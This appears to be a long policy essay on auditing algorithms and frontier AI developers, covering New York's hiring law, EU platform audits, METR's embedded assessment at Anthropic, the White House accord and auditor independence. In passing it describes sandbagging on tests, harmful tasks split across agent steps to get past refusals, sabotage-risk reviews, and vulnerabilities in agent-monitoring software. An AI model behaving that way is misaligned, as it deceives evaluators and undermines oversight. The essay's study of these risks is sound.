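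Auditors were cautious about risk assessments largely because the duties were new, there were no settled benchmarks, and an accounting firm that invented its own standard for "systemic risk" could expect a dispute with its client. These difficulties only partly excuse the auditors, who had a right to all relevant data but tested very little, even though they could have sent a few hundred reports without any standard for systemic risk.

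### X changes its auditor

The Commission was already investigating several platforms when the first audits began. EY and KPMG reached no conclusion on many of the duties under investigation, reasoning that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body to which EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO belong, recommends this approach in many cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows an auditor to skip a duty for this reason.

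FTI Consulting, X's auditor, went ahead anyway. It gave negative opinions on two duties concerning systemic risk and described what was missing. For instance, X said it had assessed the risks from its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X also has a policy of leaving some borderline posts up while showing them to fewer people. X had treated this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI expected it to also consider whether leaving the posts up created risk.

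X refused to carry out the recommendations. In its implementation report, it cited the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the law meant, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired BDO for the second round of audits, and BDO withheld its conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating.

X's record now looks better on paper. KPMG found no negative conclusions on any individual duty for X in 2025, and attributes the negative overall opinion to the number of open investigations. X may have improved in some areas during the year. But on the duties that BDO skipped, the change comes from the auditor's policy, because FTI had faced the same investigation, which had been open since December 2023.

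X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, and the law permits it. But the shopping site AliExpress was the only other one of the original 19 services to change auditors, and firms that compete for this work will have noticed what happened to FTI.

### What explains the different results

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employers using certain hiring tools, who judge for themselves whether they are covered | Platforms and search engines that the Commission has named |
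| Criteria | One calculation, no pass mark | Dozens of duties, many of them vague, with an opinion on each |
| Access | Left largely to the auditor and the employer to arrange | A right to all relevant data |
| Publication | A summary on the employer's own website | The audit and the platform's response, with confidential parts removed |
| Enforcement | A city agency, mainly after complaints; up to $1,500 per violation per day | The Commission; fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |

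The difference in scope probably explains most of the gap in publication. KPMG lists 25 services that had to be audited in 2025, and 23 of them had published a report by December. The Commission can ask the other two, the shopping site Temu and the adult site XNXX, why they had not. Nobody can draw up such a list for New York. The platforms are also far richer than most employers and have large legal departments, so a list alone would not have brought New York to 92 per cent. But 23 of the 26 employers that replied to the Cornell survey said that the law did not apply to them, which suggests that letting employers decide whether the law covers them matters a great deal. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the score.

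Publication rules also affect which results the public sees. Platforms have to publish bad audits, and in 2024 every service except Wikipedia had at least one negative conclusion. A New York employer can withhold a bad audit at little risk, because outsiders cannot tell that employer from one with no tool. A public register of every completed audit, filed by the auditor rather than the employer, would make withholding results much harder.

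New York's criteria are better than the DSA's in at least one respect, because two auditors with the same data should arrive at the same impact ratio, and a reader can compare employers. However, the law covers only a narrow part of what can go wrong in hiring. The DSA covers much more, but its auditors can give the same opinion after applying different standards.

Auditors' access to the systems explains less about the results of these audits than one might expect. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the New York rules do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence to collect, and that an employer may exclude some periods of past data if it discloses this. DSA auditors had far stronger rights of access but still declined to give any assurance about the platforms' algorithms. Full access is of limited use to an auditor whose contract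 rules out interpreting the law and whose client can hire someone else next year.

Neither law has shown whether audits reduce harm. In New York, the missing audits make it impossible to track bias over time. In the EU, the fall in negative conclusions might reflect better conduct, better paperwork or more cautious auditors, and the reports rarely give enough detail to tell which.

Enforcement was slow under both laws, but at least the EU's authority has used its powers. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, the first fine under the DSA. It relied on its own investigation, though, and Albert reports that it had not said whether auditors may withhold conclusions while it investigates. A short statement that auditors must still give their conclusions would restore an outside opinion on the duties that worry the Commission most.

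## How far are the developers of the most advanced AI audited?

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, mostly decide for themselves whether to be audited, while the largest online platforms in the EU have to hire an auditor every year. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of December 2025 and concluded that frontier AI auditing did not yet exist by their definition, which is outsiders checking a company's safety and security claims with deep access to information that the company does not publish.

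### Practice at the end of 2025

Most outside evaluators had black-box access, the same access as an ordinary user. A few had early or deeper access. Government institutes in Britain and the United States, for instance, had tried reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers and evaluators negotiated the terms case by case in confidential contracts, and the developer could influence when the test took place, what it covered and what anyone published. Companies release a "system card" with each new model, but some cards mentioned outside testing without naming the testers or describing their methods.

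The tests were also one-off. Evaluators measured what a model could do, such as help with a cyberattack, and increasingly what it tended to do, such as deceive its users. They paid much less attention to how the company made decisions about risk. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which a test of this kind can be accurate and still mislead people about the company:

- The evaluator tests the public chatbot, while a more capable model with wider permissions runs inside the company.
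- The company loosens a filter or connects a new tool a week after the test, and the same model becomes more dangerous.
- A model refuses a harmful request in a single chat but helps to fulfil it when an agent splits the task into many steps.
- The public service is secure but the servers that store the model are not. Someone who steals the model can run it without the safeguards that the evaluator tested.

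There were already some more ambitious examples, such as OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's systems. In October 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models, published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR checked the argument against unredacted drafts and other internal material. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this review among the first audits at the lowest of their assurance levels. METR thought its methods would not have withstood a developer trying to game the review.

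### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a three-week test from a three-year inspection. They also made the cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through queries; a few internal documents | Most of what the company states | $300,000 to $600,000 |
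| AAL-2, moderate | Several months at least | Part of the inside of key systems; safety documents, decision records, staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The inside of every model; any system, process or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
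| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus the hardware and unannounced visits | That nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor runs private tests for dangerous capabilities, switches the safety filters on and off, and interviews a few key staff. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor spends three weeks testing a system through an API, which lets other software send queries to a model, and reports "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". Each qualification matters, because a more skilled tester might have drawn out the capability in the fourth week, and the company might have another system that nobody mentioned. Some professions would not call an assessment at this level an audit.

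An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor also looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditor then compares the release records with the release policy and checks the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough. Typically, the auditor would conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for this model. An audit at this level should detect careless work and cherry-picked results, but might miss determined fraud.

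At AAL-3, the auditor has authority to look anywhere and reviews major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also needs compute accounting, which tracks how the company used its computing power. If the chips could have done 100 units of work last month and the known training runs and services account for 85, the auditor asks about the other 15. With good enough accounts, the auditor could conclude that the company had hidden no training run above an agreed size.

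At AAL-4, the auditor assumes that the company is trying to cheat and has plenty of money to do so. These audits are modeled on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think they might one day verify compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Several teams would work independently. Chips would certify which programs they were running, and inspectors would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees could earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power.

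In January 2026 the group judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. On the technical side, nobody had reliable enough records of compute use, or tamper-evident logs that covered a whole company. Secure enclaves, a promising way for an auditor to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other, had worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use. There were organisational obstacles too, because a company would have to give outsiders access to everything for years. The group guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Until then, it recommended AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 for the most advanced.

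### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work under these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, who had company equipment and desks. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

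By then METR was nine weeks into a study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each model helps build the next, the company may have less and less time to test a model before a stronger one exists. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, data on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. It also interviewed about 15 people. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the access exceeded METR's expectations, though Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. One of the most useful things it learned was the date each model became available to most employees, because someone who follows only public releases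 can't tell that a stronger model has been in use inside the company for months.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, adds that METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

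### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's analytical choices, such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low,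 or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Something other than AI might have caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, for example, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest.

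Employees gave a far higher figure for their own work. In informal polls on the company's chat system, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

The two figures may nevertheless be compatible. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve because researchers find better methods and because companies use more computing power. If each had supplied half of the old growth, and computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double, since ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas, so working faster helps them only up to a point. In Cotra's simple model, their labour has to speed up by the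 square of the speed-up in methods, so methods improving three times as fast requires labour to be nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when everyone works faster, so Cotra settles on roughly ten, adding that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered, and it did so, stating that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers make faster progress. The redacted details included estimates of algorithmic progress, some key intermediate measures and forecasts.

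Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark analysis, but not most of the evidence that led METR to settle on twice as fast. The benchmark analysis on its own would support almost anything from slightly faster to three times as fast. The estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration is even harder to check.

A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions on 27 November. A week later White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

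The assessment does not exactly match any one AAL. It lasted eleven weeks and drew on internal records and interviews across the company, which is typical of AAL-2. But METR did not run the models it was assessing, and Anthropic cancelled the check on computing power, which concerned records that an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to get. The assessment also covered only the speed of research, not the company's overall safety. Anthropic had given more access to its files than almost any competitor, but the assessment still falls short of what Brundage and colleagues recommended for companies in its position.

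### The August risk report and the factor of two

METR also reviews Anthropic's risk reports on its own models. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section of the February report on AI that automates research. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

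The August report contained a more consequential problem. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR had also seen the private version, in which, as Brinsa recounts, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public sentence was literally defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. Only someone with both versions could have made this criticism, which is a good argument for giving auditors inside access.

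The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

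In the prospectus for its share offering, filed in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's results as showing that Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to state that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It is unclear whether METR's review prompted the change.

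Two careful auditors could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold, even though it includes a number. The policy concerns overall progress, while METR measured well-specified tasks. The policy also compares the present with the fastest earlier period, but METR used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, and progress may have been slow then. If the fastest sustained rate had been 1.2 times the average, METR's 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. The word "expects" also allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met, or not met, based on a forecast that no outsider can test. Anthropic could fix most of these problems by specifying the index, the baseline period and the range of uncertainty at which it will act.

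### The other developers

For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR studied the risk that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to internal models, including their chains of thought. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its secrets METR could publish, but had no control over the conclusions.

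Bot Mutiny describes another exercise, in which METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI examining the software that the company uses to monitor its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has repaired the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified the repairs.

METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It does not list SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, or the chipmaker Nvidia, though both have promised the American government that they will hire an auditor.

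### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The accord's four commitments included working with independent external auditors or evaluators, but it set no dates for meeting them.

The dates came on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026 each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By then it must also announce a timetable for controls that keep its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies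 also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments remain voluntary and that no deadline has been set for auditors to finish. A company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive a report in 2029 and still have met its commitment.

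The published terms also leave the content of the audit to the companies. "Model safety" is a principle, but an auditor needs criteria, which for now can only come from the company or the auditor. The internal standards might serve as criteria, but they are due a month after the auditor arrives, and each company writes its own. The White House has not specified what access the auditor must get, whether anyone outside the company will see the report, or what happens if the findings are bad. Both an AAL-1 test of a single chatbot and years of unrestricted inspection would satisfy the terms.

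The board review is the most promising part, because a board has the power to act on bad news. An audit report could help it use that power better, but by 31 January some auditors will have been at work for less than five weeks.

### What the law requires

Two American states and the European Union have binding rules for frontier developers. None of them requires a full outside audit of the company, though the EU comes closest.

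| Rules | Role of outside assessors | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Under the code, independent evaluators normally test the riskiest models before release | The European Commission's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | The company describes how it uses third parties and how far they were involved | The state attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | The state attorney general, with a new oversight office |

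The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, but lets them use their own staff. Companies that sign the code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, also promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but companies that don't sign have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

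These duties require a company to have a model tested, but not to let an auditor read its decision records or count its chips, so all four errors that Brundage and colleagues describe remain possible. The code does call for internal assurance of the company's risk management and, "as appropriate", external assurance.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could arguably comply by stating that it rarely uses third parties and that none evaluated the model. But the law also requires each company to follow its own framework, so if a company commits to a yearly outside audit there, the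 attorney general can enforce that commitment, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, as amended, largely follows California's law. Both laws cover less than the European code. According to Brundage and colleagues, they fully cover information security but only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither covers harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, which the code partly covers.

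Congress has passed no law on auditing the developers of advanced AI. By early December 2026, members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases such a model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, much as METR now works inside Anthropic, except that the company could not ask them to leave. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and would set no binding federal safety standards.

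### A start or a substitute?

Supporters of voluntary audits can point to other industries. Leaders of American aviation campaigned for the Air Commerce Act of 1926 because they thought passengers would not trust aeroplanes without federal safety standards. Manufacturers have long paid Underwriters Laboratories to certify their products because customers avoid goods without its mark. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments could do the work alone, since few can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. They favour private auditors under public supervision, as in finance. On this view, METR's experience in 2026 is practice for a legal regime, and lawmakers will write better rules because they can learn from the problems it revealed.

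Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, takes the opposite view. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company cannot withdraw. A bank cannot send its supervisors home. To present METR as a comparable check, Gyges writes, looks like an attempt to evade oversight. (How independent an evaluator in METR's position can be is a question about the whole profession.)

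Gyges wrote this in September, and Anthropic's conduct during and after METR's study supports part of it. Anthropic cancelled one check, removed most of the best evidence and turned down a parliamentary committee, and nobody could overrule it. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It criticised them anyway, and told the public that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that existed to make the company look good would have had little reason to do either.

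The charge that such audits replace regulation is harder to test. According to White's letter, Amodei has called for AI safety legislation, including a speed limit on AI that improves itself, so Anthropic at least does not present its arrangement with METR as a reason to do without laws. The accord is more open to the charge, because it lets six companies announce that they have auditors, and legislators who hear this may conclude that the problem is under control. New York's hiring law is a warning, because employers could keep bad results to themselves.

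Voluntary audits have so far produced better information than the laws have, but only from companies willing to be examined, and on terms those companies set. The terms are the easiest part to put into law. METR had the right to reveal that a redaction mattered. This right exposed none of Anthropic's secrets, and a statute could give it to every auditor. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that some regulators should receive full, unredacted reports. A public official could then check whether the evidence supports a figure of two, without the secrets being published.

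## Who should audit, who should pay, and who checks the auditor?

Most external auditors charge a fee, although METR took none for its work at Anthropic. The company being audited usually pays the fee and decides whether to hire the auditor again. An auditor who fails a vendor's tool this year may lose next year's contract to a more lenient firm. This incentive can bias even an honest auditor, who may give the vendor the benefit of the doubt a little too often.

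The standard warning is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron and also sold it consulting services. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) report the common view that these fees, and the fear of losing them, contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion. They found the same problem in other industries. Car owners tend not to go back to an emissions-testing station that fails them, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before.

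The company pymetrics paid computer scientists to audit its software for screening job candidates. They examined the code, tested the software on deliberately biased data and published their methods and results, which few hired auditors do. But pymetrics helped to frame the questions, and several of its employees were co-authors. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, report that many researchers signed an open letter criticising the company for marketing the work as a "third-party audit".

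### An experiment with the money

The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. Under its rules, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But an audit often cost less than the pollution measurements it was supposed to include, so some auditors presumably made up the readings.

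Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to try something else. They took 473 plants and put half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
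- Independent technicians repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports by 80 per cent, to about 6 per cent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one. The plants also polluted less, especially the dirtiest, which had the most to lose from an honest report.

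Duflo and colleagues introduced all four parts together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed, although other evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is unusually easy to check, since a second technician can put a probe in the same chimney. A second auditor could recalculate the hiring tool's impact ratio almost as easily, but would find it much harder to repeat a judgement about "systemic risk".

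### Four alternatives to hiring your own auditor

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditee or a regulator | All auditees, through a common fund | Setting fair fees for very different audits |
| Assignment | A regulator | The auditee or a fund | Too few qualified firms |
| Public auditor | The law | Taxpayers | Too few specialists on public salaries |
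| Insurer | The insurer | The auditee, through its premium | The insurer worries only about losses it would have to cover |

Pooled fees worked in Gujarat partly because one plant's audit is much like another's. Auditing a frontier developer could cost millions of dollars more than auditing a small vendor's hiring tool, so a single flat fee would not be reasonable for both. If the fund paid by the hour instead, auditors would earn more by working slowly.

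When a regulator assigns the auditor, the vendor can't punish an honest one, but the regulator needs a list of good auditors to choose from. In 2022 Rumman Chowdhury, then at Twitter, put the number of reputable firms auditing algorithms at 10 to 20, according to the German Marshall Fund. If the list had 15 firms, of which five had sold the vendor other services and another six knew nothing about hiring, the regulator would have four left. Compulsory rotation would shrink the list further. Its benefits are also uncertain, because an auditor who stays for years may become too friendly with the client but also learns where the problems are.

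Public auditors don't risk losing a client over a critical finding, but their capacity can be limited. The Netherlands Court of Audit audits about three algorithms a year, and a 2022 bill in Congress would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 extra staff because it had so little capacity for this work. Public auditors can also fail to test for important problems. The American standards agency NIST tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring whether it worked equally well for different ethnic groups. It began to do so after Gender Shades, a study that found high error rates for darker-skinned women.

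Insurers have good reason to want an accurate audit report because their own money is at stake. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) counts them among the parties to AI auditing, and Brundage and colleagues expect that insurers could press companies to follow audit standards before any law requires it. But an insurer pays only when somebody makes a successful claim. A job applicant who never learns that software rejected her will not make one, so the insurer has little reason to look for the fault that led to her rejection.

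For a hiring tool, assigning auditors from an approved list and paying them from a common fund seems most promising, provided someone repeats a sample of the audits. This would not solve METR's problem, because METR depends on Anthropic for access, not income. An evaluator in that position needs a legal right of access more than a new source of funding.

### What auditors want

For their field scan, Costanza-Chock and colleagues listed 438 people at 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits. They interviewed representatives of ten organisations or teams and received 152 survey replies. Fifty-six of the respondents had worked on an audit, and most of the others were researchers or campaigners.

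| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Should the law require AI audits? | 95% yes: 53% for high-stakes systems only, 42% for all |
| Should it require companies to disclose the results? | 82% yes: 42% in full, 39% key measures only |
| Who is responsible for bias in a tool that a client buys? | 86% both the vendor and the client |
| Should the law define exactly what an audit is? | 47% yes; 53% preferred standards and guidelines |

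Auditors naturally favour a law that obliges people to buy audits, but their answers do not explain the 95 per cent support. If everyone answered, about 144 people were in favour. That would include at least 88 of the 96 respondents who were not auditors, even if all 56 auditors were in favour. However, all the respondents had some connection with the field, most were American, and only three were regulators. The answer about responsibility is a criticism of New York's hiring law, which puts no duties on vendors.

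People disagreed about how much of an audit to publish. Some wanted the code, methods and results made public so that others could check them. Others would publish only the main figures, and Costanza-Chock and colleagues accept that competitors or attackers could misuse a complete report. In practice, auditors published very little. Of 43 asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results. Yet every auditor whom respondents named more than once as one of the best had published at least one audit.

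Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, explained why she could not insist that clients publish their audits: "[Clients] simply won't hire me." If the law required every client to publish, clients could not avoid it by hiring a more discreet firm. The law would still have to specify how much to publish. Restaurants display their hygiene grades to everyone, while airlines' safety audits go into a database that only approved parties can consult. Raji, Xu and colleagues favour a register with a summary of every audit, and fuller access for regulators. That would address most of the concerns on both sides, as long as the summary included the criteria, the sample and the figures, since a verdict alone would be of little use.

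### Accrediting the auditor

The survey's respondents were least enthusiastic about formal accreditation, in which a recognised body checks whether an auditor is competent. Half of them ranked it last among 13 possible reforms. Costanza-Chock and colleagues think accreditation is worth considering, but they share the worry that it could become a rubber stamp or exclude journalists and campaign groups.

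Some AI auditors can already be checked. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and procedures by which an organisation develops or uses AI. Certification bodies audit companies against it and issue certificates. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those bodies to the general rules for certifiers of management systems. The new requirements include competence criteria for the certifiers' staff, and BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of the market as the reason for these criteria. An accreditation body can use the standard to decide which certifiers to approve.

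A rejected applicant depends on a long chain of checks. The accreditation body checks the certifier, and the certifier checks the vendor's procedures, but neither has to look at the tool's scores. The vendor also still chooses and pays the certifier.

Evidence from other fields suggests that training matters more than credentials. Food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Studies of stricter licensing for accountants and dentists mostly found no improvement in their work.

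### A board to inspect auditors

A stronger check is to inspect the audits themselves. After the Enron scandal, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies and can penalise them. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite research in which auditors subject to its inspections did better work than auditors it could not inspect, and some of the weaker firms left the market. The board also encourages firms to improve quickly by not publishing defects found by its inspectors if the firm corrects them within 12 months.

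Brundage and colleagues propose a similar institution for frontier AI. It would set minimum standards, grant and revoke credentials, and fine auditors for serious violations. It would also use re-performance, in which a second auditor with the same access repeats the audit. Gujarat's technicians did much the same on their surprise visits, without needing to repeat every reading. If each reading had a 20 per cent chance of being checked, an auditor who falsified ten readings had an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that the technicians would repeat at least one of them.

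Repeating a whole AI audit costs far more than repeating a chimney reading. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their most basic level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so repeating one in five would add $60,000 to $120,000 to the average cost. Repeating a few key tests from each audit would be cheaper and might deter carelessness just as well.

### Who writes the rules for audits

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes standards for AI systems, such as a limit on bias, from standards for how to audit them. It calls for a permanent board for audit standards, because fixed standards go out of date too fast. When text-only models appeared, for example, most people assumed they could not carry out multi-step projects. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT used several instances of a language model to do so. No internal audit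 had tested for this ability. Published tests also stop being useful once they get into a model's training data.

The board would keep revising its guidance with developers, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI. It would extend audits beyond the finished model to the company's training process and attitude to safety. Auditors would report a serious failure even if the developer fixed it before release, because relying on auditors to find mistakes is itself a problem, which fixing one failure does not solve. Confidentiality agreements would be public, so that readers knew what auditors could not disclose.

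Manheim and colleagues prefer broad principles to detailed rules, and cite research on financial auditing in support. But Raji, Xu and colleagues cite a Belgian study in which a move towards rules reduced auditors' errors and made them more independent. They warn, however, that too much detail encourages box-ticking. In the EU's platform audits, some auditors simply adopted the client's reading of a vague duty, which is a reason to want more rules at the start.

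The proposal lets a coalition that includes the AI companies decide how the board is funded and structured, and whether it should accredit auditors. The board's independence would depend on these decisions. If it relied on voluntary contributions from six developers, it would depend financially on the companies whose auditors it oversaw, much as Arthur Andersen depended on fees from the companies it audited.

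As of December 2026, both boards are still proposals. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House accord requires outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent reviews of quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if customers had to buy from accredited firms. The gap in the accord is real despite this commercial interest, but the interest is a reason to examine the details of Desai's proposal, such as whether the qualifications would shut out a university laboratory or a non-profit group like METR.

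Private organizations have begun to offer their own audit schemes. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Research on audits lags behind. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing how the parts of an AI system function together, found that over half the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

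### Auditors nobody invited

Journalists, academics and campaign groups avoid the problem of depending on a paying client. They choose their own targets and can audit them again. Repeated outside audits revealed that Facebook was still showing job and housing advertisements in a discriminatory way after it had announced that it would stop.

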